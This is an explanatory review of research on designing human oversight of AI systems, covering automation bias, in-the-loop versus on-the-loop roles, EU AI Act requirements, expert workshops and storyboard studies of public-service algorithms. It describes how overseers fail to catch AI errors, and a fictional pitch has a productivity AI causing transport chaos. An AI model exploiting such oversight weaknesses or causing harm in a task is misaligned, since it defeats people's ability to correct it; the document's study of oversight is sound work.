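# Designing human oversight of AI systems: design challenges, prototypes and evidence from human-computer interaction and participatory design

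## What human oversight asks of people, and why designers treat it as a design problem

In human oversight of an AI system, a person (the overseer) monitors what the system does and intervenes when needed, to reduce the risks it creates. For example, a radiologist oversees an AI when she corrects its report on a patient's scan, and a control-room operator oversees a fleet of driverless vehicles by watching for any in trouble. European law will soon require such oversight for many uses of AI, but forty years of research on automation give good reason to expect that people will often do it badly. Researchers in human-computer interaction, the field that studies how people use computers, have responded by treating this as a design problem. They ask what an overseer would need to see and be able to do for the job to be possible.

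Checking AI-graded student tests shows how quickly oversight gets hard. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave experts in psychology and computer science two exercises with 41 answers each, which an AI had already graded. The experts had a sample solution and 20 minutes to check the AI's points, or under 15 seconds per answer. A tutor who used to grade the tests now has to guess where the AI may have made mistakes, decide how many answers to read, stay attentive through dozens of them, and take responsibility for the result.

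### What makes an overseer effective

In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) offer a working definition of oversight from a 2025 seminar of computer scientists, psychologists, lawyers and philosophers. They describe oversight as deliberate, meaning that somebody assigns it, trains people for it and gives it a place in the organisation. They judge it by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. Overseers monitor the system by comparing its behaviour with a benchmark, such as a performance threshold or a professional norm. They can intervene by correcting an output, halting a process, passing a case upward or having the system retrained. An overseer may only need to take over when the system fails, or may have to catch its individual errors. The hardest requirement is to work with the system so well that the two together outperform either alone.

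*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) adds four conditions that describe a person who could reach this goal: causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions.

Causal power is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. Overseers lack it if the stop button doesn't work or if nobody acts on what they report. Our tutor would lose it if the exam office published the AI's points before any correction could arrive. Overseers seem to notice when they lack causal power. In *Don't blame me* (2026), compared with participants who had a meaningful choice, those without one perceived a weaker link between themselves and a drone crash and felt less knowledgeable.

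Epistemic access means knowing enough about a situation, though not everything, to recognise a risk and choose an action that would reduce it. This access can weaken even when all the facts are available. For example, a judge who has seen a computer's high risk score for a defendant tends to notice the facts that fit the score.

Self-control is the overseer's ability to decide on a course of action and follow it through. Sterz and colleagues imagine a fleet of autonomous vehicles so uneventful to watch that any normal person's mind would wander. Severe lack of sleep has the same effect.

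An overseer has fitting intentions if they want to reduce the risk while giving other people's interests their due. A racist who oversees a university admissions system and overrides its high rankings of applicants of colour fails as an overseer, even with plenty of power and knowledge. In a milder case, someone who must file a report after every override may let a doubtful output stand because they fear they won't have a good explanation.

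Philosophers also require, roughly, causal power, epistemic access and self-control before they hold a person morally responsible. Sterz and colleagues therefore summarise effective oversight as moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. This implies that an organisation that appoints an overseer but withholds the necessary power or information cannot fairly blame that person when harm follows.

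Gaube and colleagues look at harm, which a researcher can at least try to count, while Sterz and colleagues examine the overseer's situation, where a researcher can look for the problem when there is more harm than hoped. Sterz and colleagues set no thresholds and deliberately leave words like "sufficient" vague, because overseeing a factory robot takes different amounts of knowledge and power than overseeing an admissions tool.

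Researchers who study oversight interfaces often disagree about how much of this a designer can influence. An oversight interface is the set of screens, alerts and controls through which an overseer sees what the AI does and acts on it. Sterz and colleagues list technical features that help oversight, including intervention options, adjustable displays, explanations and a preselection of the cases worth reviewing. In their scheme, all of these features support causal power or epistemic access. None supports self-control or intentions, which depend on such things as training, motivation, exhaustion and the design of the job. The list is only illustrative, but if it is roughly right, a better interface helps with only two of these four conditions. Faas and colleagues argue that an interface can also affect the overseer's motivation, because it shapes how monotonous or meaningful the work feels.

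### In the loop and on the loop

People often call any such person a "human in the loop". Baum and Laux (2026) argue in *Constitutive vs. Corrective* that the phrase covers two different jobs. When a person is in the loop, the process cannot produce a decision without them. When a person is on the loop, the system produces decisions by default, but the person can prevent, change or override them. A quick test is to ask what happens if the person does nothing. A tutor is in the loop if no grade counts until they sign it, and on the loop if the AI's points stand unless they object.

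Older classifications of automation do not capture this break. A well-known scale ranks systems by how much authority the machine has. At one level, the computer acts only if the human approves. At the next, it acts unless the human vetoes the action within a limited time. These levels are only one step apart on the scale, but a human who doesn't respond blocks the action at the first level and allows it at the second.

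Baum and Laux treat human oversight as an on-the-loop role. They define a human overseer as someone who is systematically prepared, and in a position, to consciously monitor the system and intervene to substantially reduce the risks. Someone who routinely clicks "approve" on every case does not meet that standard, even though the process would stop without the click.

A conscientious approver who reads each case does reduce risk. Baum and Laux can account for this because such a person holds two roles at once. Reading the case is oversight, while clicking to approve it is a step in the process. But someone whose job is to keep the process moving finds it harder to keep a critical distance from it, and Baum and Laux call this doubling of roles a design problem. One remedy is to separate the roles. A hospital, for example, can have a senior colleague or a safety officer review patterns across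 many cases, at some distance from the radiologist who handles them one by one. The other is to use tools that show operators where their judgement departs from an independent benchmark.

A person on the loop can also act at different times:

- Synchronous oversight happens while the system runs. The overseer can step in before an output takes effect.
- Asynchronous oversight happens afterwards, through logs or audits, and changes what the system does next time. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, followed eight university tutors who did this, reading anonymised chats between students and an AI learning assistant and giving feedback on at least five a week. By then the student had already had the AI's answer.
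- Anticipatory oversight happens in advance. The overseer sets limits on what the system may do, and revises them after seeing how it behaves.

A delay alone doesn't make oversight asynchronous. If a tutor checks a batch of grades a week late but before any student sees them, Baum and Laux still count the oversight as synchronous, because a correction can arrive in time.

Baum and Laux use a car to show how the categories mix. The driver must confirm each lane change, so the driver is in the loop for that decision. The car picks its own route but the driver may overrule it, which is synchronous oversight. Emergency braking is too fast for anyone to correct, so the driver can only adjust its sensitivity beforehand, which is anticipatory oversight. The driver has several roles in one trip, and each needs a different interface. Someone overseeing a system live needs alerts and a way to stop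 it. Someone reviewing logs needs search and filters, and someone setting limits needs a way to write rules and see what they would have changed. Baum and Laux expect anticipatory oversight to matter more with agents, AI systems that carry out a task in many steps, because agents may act too fast and on too large a scale for anyone to review each action. They have not yet worked this out in full.

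### Why a reliable machine is hard to supervise

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of the difficulty, based on chemical plants, power stations and flight decks. Designers of such systems regard the human operator as unreliable and automate as much as they can. They leave the operator the tasks they cannot work out how to automate, which are mostly monitoring, plus taking over when something goes wrong. Automation makes people worse at both.

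Operators can lose their skill when they only monitor a process. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level smoothly, with few actions. After years of only watching, the same operator may make it oscillate around the target, as a beginner would. Takeovers then demand more skill than usual, because they usually happen when something unusual has occurred. Operators also need time to learn the current state of the process. Manual operators would come into the control room at least a quarter of an hour before their shift to get a feel for it, but someone who must take over at once doesn't have that time.

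Oversight also requires sustained attention. Citing laboratory work from 1950, Bainbridge reports that even highly motivated people cannot keep an effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An alarm can monitor the display instead, but somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks. Asking operators to keep a log is of limited help, because people can copy down figures without taking them in.

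The most serious irony is that the plant installed the computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, who now has to check those decisions. If the computer considers more factors, and does so faster, the operator cannot follow along and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. Since human judgement was what fell short, it is unclear what standard the operator should use. Bainbridge calls this "an impossible task". Some of the proposed remedies still seem like good design advice. Automatic systems should fail obviously instead of degrading gradually, and if a human must check decisions in detail, the computer should make them by a method and at a pace the human can follow, even if this is less efficient.

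Psychologists have since named one part of the problem automation bias, the habit of using a machine's output "as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", in a definition that Sterz and colleagues quote. It isn't simply laziness, because turning to other work is a reasonable use of time when a system is nearly always right. When nothing bad happens for a while, the overseer settles into what the psychologists Parasuraman and Manzey called "learned carelessness". This leads to overreliance, which means accepting an AI output that is wrong. People also make the opposite error and overrule outputs that were correct. But Sterz and colleagues point to studies in which human operators did spot the machine's mistakes, so the evidence is mixed and doesn't prove that oversight always fails.

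Bainbridge's argument applies only partly to the tutor. The half-hour limit on watching a quiet display applies only loosely, because the tutor has something to read on every sheet. An expert can also usually judge a single answer, whereas operators could not check a plant computer in real time. But every improvement in the AI still makes errors rarer and the search for them duller. If one grade in forty is wrong, the tutor reads thirty-nine correct ones to find it. AI also makes failures harder to notice, as Gaube and colleagues note, because warning signs may be probabilistic, drift over time, or show up only across many cases, as when a grader is slightly harsh on one group of students.

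### What European law requires

*Article 14* of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to build high-risk AI systems that people can effectively oversee in use, "including with appropriate human-machine interface tools". Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, override it, and halt the system with a stop button or something similar. In *Challenges of Human Oversight*, Langer, Dachselt and colleagues' report of the 2025 seminar, the legal scholar Anne Lauber-Rönsberg observes that the Act specifies little about technical design and leaves providers to determine suitable measures. Legislators have postponed the date when Article 14 takes effect. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, it applies from 2 December 2027 to the stand-alone uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028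 to high-risk AI covered by the product legislation in Annex I. The original date for the Annex III uses, which the National Law Review says include education, was 2 August 2026. One reason for the delay is that the technical standards on how providers can comply are late.

### From a difficulty to a design challenge

A design challenge restates a difficulty as a task for designers, with a named user, a setting and a desired result. The complaint that tutors miss grading errors, for example, could become the task of helping a tutor who has 20 minutes and 82 graded answers find the ones that earned points they did not deserve. That task is specific enough for people to propose rival solutions. The interface might list the AI's least certain grades first, group similar answers so that unequal points stand out, or hide the AI's points until the tutor has formed an opinion. Each proposal rests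 on a different guess about why tutors miss errors. Gaube and colleagues offer a useful checklist of whether overseers have the right information, can detect the relevant signs in it, and interpret those signs correctly. Sorting by certainty helps with detection, and hiding the AI's points keeps them from influencing the tutor's interpretation.

Restating the difficulty as a task for interface designers may lead everyone to assume that the interface is the cause. The tutor may just need two hours. Gaube and colleagues mention productivity targets that reward people for accepting AI outputs quickly, and redesigning the interface doesn't remove those targets. A well-made design challenge allows for solutions that don't involve the interface.

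Designers have several ways to work on such a challenge before a finished system exists. One is participatory design, in which people who will use a system or be affected by it help make decisions about its design. Much of this happens in co-design workshops, where participants and researchers work out requirements and prototypes together.

A storyboard is a short sequence of drawn or captioned frames that shows how someone would use a system in a particular situation. It lets people respond to an idea nobody has built, or to an event too rare or harmful to stage. However, their responses to a story may differ from how they would act in the real situation.

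A low-fidelity prototype is a rough, cheap model of an interface, often made of paper. Its roughness is useful because it encourages people to change the design, for example by moving a paper button or tearing it off. However, it cannot show how well the design works for someone on their sixtieth case of the day.

In a Wizard of Oz study, the participant uses what appears to be a working system while a hidden person, the wizard, performs some of its apparent functions. This lets researchers watch how people behave with an AI that does not exist yet. How well the findings apply to a real AI depends largely on whether the wizard makes the kind of mistakes it would make. A design probe is any prototype that researchers build to learn how people respond to an idea, with no plan to release it.

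These methods produce different kinds of evidence, and so do experiments, field studies and reviews. For example, a group of nurses liking a storyboard does not prove that they would catch more errors with the finished tool.

| Kind of evidence | Question it can answer | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Expert workshop | Which difficulties do specialists think designers should work on? | Whether overseers have the same priorities |
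| Storyboard study | How do workers and affected people judge a use of AI before it exists? | What they would do in the situation |
| Co-design workshop | What do overseers ask for, and why? | Whether it would help them |
| Wizard of Oz study | How do people behave with a system that seems to work? | Whether a real AI would behave as the wizard did |
| Controlled experiment | Does one interface lead people to catch more errors than another? | Whether the effect lasts in a real job |
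| Field study | What becomes of oversight over weeks of ordinary work? | Which of many causes produced the change |
| Argument from reviews | Across many studies, can better interfaces be enough? | Whatever the underlying studies failed to measure |

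## Expert workshops that turn difficulties into design tasks

Designers need to know what makes oversight difficult before they can choose a problem to work on. Twenty-nine specialists listed the difficulties at Dagstuhl Seminar 25272, held from 29 June to 4 July 2025 at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science research meetings. They came from artificial intelligence, human-computer interaction, psychology, philosophy, law and human factors, the study of how people work with machines.

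The organisers set aside the first morning for short talks in which participants introduced their research and goals, according to Schloss Dagstuhl's *Seminar Schedule*. From Tuesday to Thursday, the participants split into working groups, and Langer and colleagues collected the groups' summaries in their report.

### What the specialists listed

The human factors group's list included attention, workload, motivation, training and automation bias. The group described much of the list as "old human factors wine in a new bottle", and most of it is familiar from Bainbridge's work. The group also asked for tools that keep a history of events, automate part of the monitoring and help with handovers.

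The technical group asked what engineers would have to build. An overseer needs to know that stopping a system is safe, so engineers have to identify fail-safe states, which are conditions the system can fall back to without causing harm. The group also wanted sandboxes and simulations for testing oversight, and ways to measure how much human effort it takes. It warned that some requirements may be impossible to meet, as researchers have already found with definitions of fairness.

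The lawyers concluded that legal criteria alone cannot determine when oversight is good enough, because any threshold requires a value judgement. They asked whether the EU's AI Act permits highly autonomous AI in high-risk settings, and what an organisation must do if it outsources oversight. In a separate talk, Anne Lauber-Rönsberg asked what happens when no organisation deploys the system, as with a smart toy that a family uses at home.

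A fourth group, which worked on evaluation, proposed measuring the organisation's costs, the overseer's knowledge and mental load, the accuracy of the support tools, and the AI system's performance with and without oversight. The last comparison matters most, because an overseer can be knowledgeable, motivated and well equipped and still make no difference to the results.

Most entries on these lists, such as "workload", are topics and not yet design challenges. Participants got closer to design tasks when they discussed particular jobs.

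### Matching applicants and supervising vehicles

One group studied platforms that match applicants to jobs. An overseer there has to watch for individual matches that are wrong, and also for harm to a whole group of applicants, which the algorithm can disadvantage over a long period while each match looks reasonable. The participants therefore wanted dashboards that combine individual and aggregate data. They also wondered what a "safe state" would mean for such a platform. A car can pull over, but pausing a platform leaves applicants waiting, and letting it run may continue the discrimination.

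Gaube and colleagues later worked out a hiring case in more detail. They imagined an AI that scores recorded video interviews from 0 to 100. One part transcribes the applicant's answers, and another, trained on data from 1,000 earlier applicants, rates those answers. Poor audio causes transcription errors, especially for applicants whose first language isn't English, and these errors can lower their scores.

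Three people oversee this system. A hiring manager checks individual applicants, using a tool that warns of bad audio and frequent transcription errors. A technician monitors fairness measures across all applicants, and a compliance officer judges whether the problems the others report are fairness issues. Gaube and colleagues recorded each person's duties and powers in a template. This exercise on paper was useful because it revealed a risk that two designated overseers would each leave a problem for the other to handle.

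The exercise also leaves some practical problems open. For example, calculating a transcript's error rate requires a correct transcript to compare it with. Nobody has one for a new applicant, so the hiring manager's warning tool could only estimate the rate.

Another Dagstuhl group imagined a person who remotely oversees a fleet of driverless vehicles. The overseer receives a request when a vehicle meets a critical situation, rather than watching the vehicles continuously. The vehicle's software makes any decision too urgent to wait for a person. Passengers can intervene only by contacting the overseer.

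This arrangement spares the overseer hours of watching a quiet screen, but each request interrupts their other work. They then have to understand a street they haven't been watching, from a distance and with limited information. Several vehicles may need help at once. The overseer can change a route, call in a task force or put the vehicle into a safe state if there is one; stopping on a railway crossing, for example, isn't safe.

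The group recommended giving the overseer some context before they take over: the type of vehicle, its location, the reason for the request and the possible courses of action, perhaps as preselected options. This helps with problems that the vehicle's software detects, but if the software misses one, the overseer may hear of it only when a passenger calls.

### Oversight failures as fiction

The participants also tried design fiction, which means inventing a story about a possible technology to explore how people would live with it. Nava Tintarev of Maastricht University asked groups to pitch an episode of *Black Mirror*, a television series about the dark side of near-future technologies. The groups wrote five pitches of a few sentences each.

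In "Train Wreck", an employee of a government transport department notices chaos in public transport and questions his superiors. He learns that decisions by his own AI productivity tool caused it. His employer had encouraged him to use the tool for efficiency, and he had given the authorisation himself. He is a human in the loop who approves things without really overseeing them.

"Border Control AI" follows Otto, a border agent who found deep meaning in making his own decisions until AI systems took over and his role became a formality. New measures are supposed to keep humans responsible, but Otto feels powerless, resorts to workarounds and burns out. He lacks causal power, one of the four conditions for an effective overseer, but he can still be blamed.

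It is easier to see why motivation matters from Otto's story than from the single word on the human factors list. However, because the participants had to write dystopias, the pitches suggest ways oversight could fail but not how likely these failures are. The participants later proposed writing a design fiction paper based on the exercise.

### From whiteboard notes to prototypes

Several of the Dagstuhl participants went on to organise workshops called AI CHAOS! at research conferences. Khadar, Cecil and colleagues (2026), in *AI CHAOS! 2nd Workshop on the Challenges for Human Oversight of AI*, laid out a procedure for turning difficulties into designs in two 90-minute sessions. They planned it for April 2026 at CHI, a major conference on human-computer interaction. It has six steps:

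1. Before the workshop, applicants describe what they mean by oversight and send in examples of good and bad oversight. The organisers choose about ten examples from different settings.
2. The people who sent these examples present them in lightning talks, which share 75 minutes. Participants can write notes and opinions on a virtual whiteboard.
3. During the break, the organisers look through the notes for themes and reframe them as design challenges.
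4. The participants form one group for each example, with about five people per group if 50 attend. Each group picks a challenge and spends 25 minutes designing an answer for its own setting. It produces something like a storyboard, a low-fidelity prototype or a script for a Wizard of Oz study.
5. For 30 minutes, participants examine other groups' designs and look for failures, biases and unintended consequences. Organisers stay with the designs to explain them.
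6. The groups return to their own designs and spend 15 minutes discussing how to fix the problems.

This procedure applies every challenge to a particular setting, which the Dagstuhl lists did not do. It also includes criticism from people who didn't make the design and have less reason to defend it.

The third step has the most influence on the results, and the organisers do it alone during a break. Suppose several notes are about operators receiving too many alerts. The organisers could turn this into a task about ranking alerts, which leads to a new screen, or one about how many machines a person should supervise, which leads to hiring more people. The groups can choose among the tasks, but the plan sets aside no time for rewriting them.

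Khadar and colleagues also listed six questions for researchers in human-computer interaction. In brief, they ask how to:

- communicate an AI system's reasoning, uncertainty and limits so that people can act on them;
- give overseers timely and safe opportunities to intervene;
- help overseers judge a system's reliability accurately, so that they rely on it neither too much nor too little;
- protect overseers' motivation, autonomy and job satisfaction;
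- assign responsibility and make it clear who holds it;
- account for power, governance and law.

In 25 minutes, a group can sketch a way to intervene but would struggle to settle who is legally responsible. Khadar and colleagues also think the field should decide whether human oversight is desirable. Their design activity gives groups little room to conclude that it isn't, since each group has to produce a design for effective oversight.

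### What the workshops have produced so far

The organisers of the CHI workshop promised a blog post with general guidelines and pictures of the groups' designs, followed by an article in the magazine *Interactions*. Neither appears to have come out by early December 2026. The workshop's procedure is public, but there is no published evidence of how well it worked.

In *AI CHAOS! 1st Workshop on the Challenges for Human Oversight of AI*, Schrills, Kahr and colleagues (2026) planned the workshop for IUI 2026, a conference on intelligent user interfaces scheduled for March. The conference eventually took place in July, after the date set for the second AI CHAOS! workshop. ACM IUI (2026) listed the first workshop among the conference's highlights but reported no findings from it. Schrills and colleagues had promised a blog post about the small-group discussions shortly after the workshop, but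 it doesn't appear to have been published.

The IUI workshop accepted twelve papers on psychological phenomena, shared oversight, and governance and design. One of them is *Don't blame me*, the experiment with drone crashes. The collected papers do not seem to have been published yet, since another of them, *Human Oversight-by-Design for Accessible Generative IUIs*, is listed as in press by its authors' university.

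The framework by Gaube and colleagues is a more substantial result of the Dagstuhl seminar. They tried out their template on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnostics. However, they filled it in themselves, and they acknowledge that detailed answers also require people who work directly with the AI system on the task.

Few such people took part in the seminar, if any. Of the 29 participants, 26 worked at universities, and the others came from a research centre, Microsoft and Germany's federal office for information security. The three meetings also involved some of the same people. Five of the twelve organisers of the CHI workshop had taken part in the seminar, as had four of the five organisers of the IUI workshop. A problem identified at all three meetings therefore has weaker support than one identified by three independent groups.

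In a talk at Dagstuhl, Motahhare Eslami of Carnegie Mellon University described how expert audits often miss harms that the public experiences, particularly people in marginalised communities, while ordinary users find some of these harms themselves. Experts who list the difficulties of oversight without affected people may have similar blind spots, which is one reason other researchers make storyboards with them.

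The experts' lists are still a good place to look for problems, partly because many of the items match findings from decades of research on automation. The proposed solutions have much less support. Neither the seminar's report nor the CHI plan includes a test with working overseers.

### An illustration: a shuttle stops in a side street

The fleet supervisor's problem, used here as an invented example, illustrates the whole procedure. The difficulty is understanding a distant situation quickly. The design challenge might be to help a supervisor of 30 driverless shuttles, who is busy when one of them stops, understand the street around that shuttle within 20 seconds, well enough to choose a suitable action or reject all the suggested ones.

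A group could start with a storyboard:

| Frame | Picture | Caption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A supervisor on the phone | Mona is helping a passenger who left a bag in shuttle 7. |
| 2 | A shuttle behind a van in a narrow street | Shuttle 12 stops, and a request appears at the edge of Mona's screen. |
| 3 | Mona's screen | She puts the passenger on hold and opens the request. It reads "Parked van blocks lane". |
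| 4 | Mona's hand on the mouse | She looks at three options and picks "Pass on the left". |
| 5 | The shuttle driving away | The stop has lasted 18 seconds. Mona goes back to her call. |

The group then makes a paper version of the screen from frame 3. The shuttle's type, its location and the reason for the request go at the top, as the Dagstuhl group recommended. A small map and a photo from the front camera go below them. Three sticky notes serve as buttons labeled "Pass on the left", "Wait" and "Take another route".

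To find out how people behave under time pressure, the group also writes a script for a Wizard of Oz study. It would need a simple on-screen version of the paper design. The wizard sits in another room, plays the part of the shuttle's software and follows these instructions:

- At the start, phone the participant and ask about a lost bag.
- After one minute, send the request from shuttle 12 with a photo of a parked van. When the participant picks an option, wait two seconds and move the shuttle on the map.
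- If the participant asks for another camera view, send it after five seconds.
- After four minutes, send a request from shuttle 20 with the same label and a similar photo. This time, the side camera shows a police officer closing the road. Note whether the participant asks for that view before choosing an option.

Another group then looks for failures. It notices that if the software mistakes a closed road for a parked van, the same error determines the label, the photo and the buttons. Because everything on the screen is consistent, Mona has little reason to doubt it, and "Pass on the left" could send the shuttle into an accident scene. The preselected options save time when the software is right but mislead her when it is wrong, which is when she most needs to step in. The group also points out that the screen has no button for rejecting every suggestion, although the challenge required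 one.

The designers could add the missing button and show every camera view for a few seconds before the options appear. But showing the views first would slow Mona down on every request, including the many where the van is just parked, and other shuttles may be waiting. Neither group can tell from a drawing whether the delay is worth it. They may also have misunderstood the job. A working supervisor might tell them that another team answers the phone, or that calls come so often that nobody could look at a new request within 20 seconds.

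## Storyboards and scenarios with workers and affected people

A working supervisor could correct Mona's storyboard in a few minutes, before anyone programs her screen. Researchers rely on such corrections when they show drawings to people who work with an AI system or are affected by its decisions. In public services, they have used storyboards, comics and sketches to ask who should check an AI system and who should be able to object to it.

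### How a few drawings produce evidence

Designers borrowed storyboards from film studios, which used them to plan scenes, as Zamani (2024) explains in *Facilitating Equality, Diversity and Inclusion in Collaborative Research*. Each frame shows who is present at one moment, what they are trying to do and how the system responds. Designers often leave the screen vague because people who see a detailed one tend to discuss its buttons rather than more basic issues with the job.

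The frames also leave a lot out. Mona's don't show whether the parked van was her first request of the day or her fortieth, or how often "Pass on the left" is the wrong choice. A supervisor who likes the storyboard has only approved a case where the software works, so researchers who want to learn about oversight also have to draw cases where it fails.

A single storyboard also gets a verdict on only one idea. Davidoff, Lee and colleagues (2007), in *Rapidly Exploring Application Design Through Speed Dating*, proposed showing people many. As in the romantic version, participants meet a series of possibilities briefly and work out what they want by comparing them. Davidoff and colleagues developed the method while studying smart homes for families in which both parents work. It has two stages:

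- In need validation, researchers draw storyboards of needs they think they have observed, and ask participants whether they recognise them.
- In user enactments, participants act out short scenes in a rough set. The researchers vary the scenes systematically to cover the design questions they haven't settled.

Scenarios that go too far are useful because people often discover a limit only when a story crosses it. A hypothetical series for shuttle supervisors could begin with software that detects a supervisor's slow reactions and suggests a break. In the next storyboard, the software passes some of her vehicles to a colleague, and in the last it reports her to her manager. If supervisors welcome the first and reject the last, the designers have learned, before any code is written, where help turns into surveillance.

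Comicboarding gives people an unfinished comic strip to complete. It suits participants who read with difficulty or have little practice at brainstorming. In *Understanding Frontline Workers' and Unhoused Individuals' Perspectives on AI*, Kuo, Jones and colleagues (2023) adapted the method to study an algorithm that ranked homeless people for housing. A US county had used the algorithm for more than two years. The homes that became available there could serve fewer than half of the people who needed one.

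When someone applied, a county worker pressed a button and the algorithm looked up the person's administrative records. It predicted the likelihood of three events if the person stayed homeless for another 12 months: more than four emergency room visits, a mental health hospital stay paid for by Medicaid (public health insurance), and a jail booking. It used these predictions to calculate a score from 1 to 10, which decided the waiting lists the person joined.

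Kuo and colleagues drew eight comic strips, each about one part of the system's design, such as its training data or the outcomes it predicts. Each strip set the scene in a few panels, then left one blank with an open question. The researcher waited until the participant had answered before revealing the final panel, which showed what the county had done. People who see the official answer first may just comment on it instead of thinking of their own.

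The 21 participants were four county workers, five people from non-profit services and twelve people who were or had been homeless. They took part one at a time because homeless people might not speak freely in front of county staff, and the researchers passed anonymous answers between the groups. Participants could also talk about the character in the comic when they didn't want to talk about themselves. On average, each person took part for 108 minutes.

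### What workers need in order to disagree with a score

The county workers met applicants face to face, so they were well placed to notice a bad score. Officially, they could replace it with one based on a questionnaire or, in rare cases, file a request to have the person prioritised, but the county discouraged both. One worker said of the questionnaire, "we're really not supposed to do that". The same worker described a man with schizophrenia who had lived in abandoned houses for two years and scored only three. Getting him any services took a lot of personal effort.

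The workers didn't know how the algorithm calculated its scores either. One worker said the developers had told a supervisor not to ask "what's in the sausage". In Sterz and colleagues' terms, these overseers lacked epistemic access and much of their causal power.

They had still spotted likely errors. One worker pointed out that a person who used to visit the emergency room every week and then stopped might have moved into a tent. Their health would probably be worse, but the records would show fewer visits. Participants wanted frontline workers to have authority to override the score and thorough training in when to do it.

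Designers who hear a demand for more authority still have to work out what to put on the screen. In *Why Do I Care What's Similar?*, Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022) got closer to an answer by using sketches of possible interfaces. They visited the child welfare office of Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call screeners took reports of possible child maltreatment and recommended which ones to investigate. An algorithm scored each report from 1 to 20 for the likelihood that the child would be placed outside the home within two years. Supervisors made the final decision, but they had to go through an override process to drop a case that scored 18 or more.

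Twelve screeners and supervisors took part over two visits. The researchers brought three ideas to the first visit and developed seven more from what they heard and saw there. They sketched seven of the ten. The interviews took place during working hours, so not everyone saw every idea.

One interface would let workers add or remove factors and watch the score change, and all eight workers who considered it expected it to help them. Six of eight liked a list of what the algorithm had and hadn't taken into account. Another sketch pointed out factors the worker might have missed. Six of the seven people who saw it found it at least somewhat helpful, but all seven said its value would depend on the details.

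One factor in that sketch was that this was the mother's fourth referral. A screener objected that all four calls could be about the same incident. The screener explained that people in a feud report each other repeatedly, so the score ends up very high whatever actually happened. A designer without experience of the job would probably not have thought of this. It means that screeners must be able to open the earlier reports from the list and read them.

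All five workers who discussed the algorithm's purpose felt that it predicted a different risk from the one they assessed. They mainly wanted to know whether a child was in danger now, while the score estimated the risk of removal from the home over two years. A high score and a decision not to investigate could therefore both be reasonable. An interface that presents every such disagreement as a mistake would mislead the supervisor.

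The sketches also brought out discomfort with some standard ideas in statistics, including comparison with similar past cases. *Sibyl* (2021) had already reported the same objection from child welfare screeners, who worried about a screen that showed the histories of similar families. Their profession discourages deciding a case on that basis because it can lead to bias or self-fulfilling prophecies. The designers left the screen out of the decision tool, but county officials thought it could help people investigate the model's unusual predictions afterwards. A display that is wrong for deciding cases may therefore still be useful for reviewing the system later.

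Workers can like a tool that doesn't improve their decisions. A screener who can remove factors from a score may find a real error, or may keep removing factors until the score matches their first impression. Kawakami and colleagues cite experiments in which explanations made people rely too much on an algorithm, even when its errors were so large that people might have noticed them without the explanations.

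### Objecting from outside

Most people affected by a public AI system's decisions never see its interface. The homeless participants in the comicboarding study had opinions about much more than the interface. Some objected to ranking people for housing at all. Others accepted that the county had to choose, but thought the algorithm favoured people who caused trouble or expense for others over those who suffered quietly. Overseers who check scores one by one would miss people who never applied and so never received a score, a group one street medicine provider worried about.

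The participants also disagreed with each other, so consulting affected people does not give designers a single set of instructions. One service provider asked how a system could be fair without considering race, while several homeless participants preferred a process that ignored race.

They all wanted regular opportunities to comment. Service providers had been able to discuss changes to the questions in the county's old questionnaire at least once a year, but they said this stopped when the county introduced the algorithm. Using the comic strips, people with no training in AI found specific weaknesses in the algorithm's data and predictions. This suggests that the public can give useful feedback, although a county worker doubted it because the algorithm is so complex.

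In *Contestable Camera Cars*, Alfrink, Keller and colleagues (2023) approached the problem from the perspective of the officials who would have to respond. Amsterdam used cars with cameras to check whether drivers had paid for parking. If a driver apparently hadn't, a human reviewer looked at four photos to check that the software had read the number plate correctly and that the driver wasn't, for example, unloading. In doubtful cases, the reviewer sent a colleague on a scooter. Drivers could also see the photos online and appeal.

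The researchers imagined a similar car that looks for rubbish in the streets. They drew a storyboard, and a filmmaker helped them turn it into a film of just under two minutes. Unlike Mona's storyboard, it shows the system going wrong. People avoid places where they feel watched, the software mistakes other objects for rubbish, and its predictions go out of date. Residents then ask for an explanation, contact the city and discuss their concerns with a representative, and together they decide what to do. As one of the resulting improvements, a person checks the images before anyone collects the supposed rubbish.

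In 2022, 17 of the city's civil servants watched the film and discussed it in interviews. They broadly liked the idea of a city that listens to objections, but Alfrink and colleagues identified 13 obstacles from the interviews. One was that some residents complain more than others. Affluent neighbourhoods reported more stray rubbish and got better service as a result. The city's real experiment with rubbish detection was partly an attempt to correct this, so a system that changed in response to each complaint could bring that unfairness back.

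Staff time was another obstacle. One official compared the task to freedom of information requests, where the city was two years behind. The organisation also had trouble passing on what it heard, because its software for managing faults took reports from human reviewers but not directly from residents. Some objections would really be about a policy, which politicians would have to change before developers could change the software.

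The law already required a person to be involved when the city enforced a rule. Alfrink and colleagues concluded that this check served legal compliance more than quality control. They recommended that cities also look for patterns across appeals and report them to developers and policy-makers.

No residents took part in these interviews. Officials know what it takes to answer a complaint, but they can only guess how many people would make one. Ten of the 17 interviewees worked in urban innovation and research, so staff who handle complaints every day might have mentioned other problems.

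### Who draws the pictures

The researchers in these studies largely decided what the pictures showed, and a story can make one answer look natural. In the Amsterdam film, every objection leads to a better camera car. Viewers could say that the city shouldn't have such a car, but they didn't see a version in which residents got rid of it.

The problem also arises outside public services. *Scenarios in Computing Research* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 59 studies that used scenarios to explore new technologies, 21 of them mainly about AI. It repeats an earlier scholar's warning that scenarios "are always selective and political", even when their makers aim to be objective.

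Li and Dow (2026) criticise a similar imbalance in research that tries to build empathy between designers and users. The designer usually starts the exchange, then interprets the user's story and tells it to others. Li and Dow want users to take the lead, and they see generative AI as a way for more people to express themselves. It could help the many people who can't draw, or are embarrassed to try, to make storyboards. But if a participant asks an image generator for a caseworker looking at a score, the picture will also contain a face, an office and a mood that the participant never chose. Researchers would have to ask which details the participant meant.

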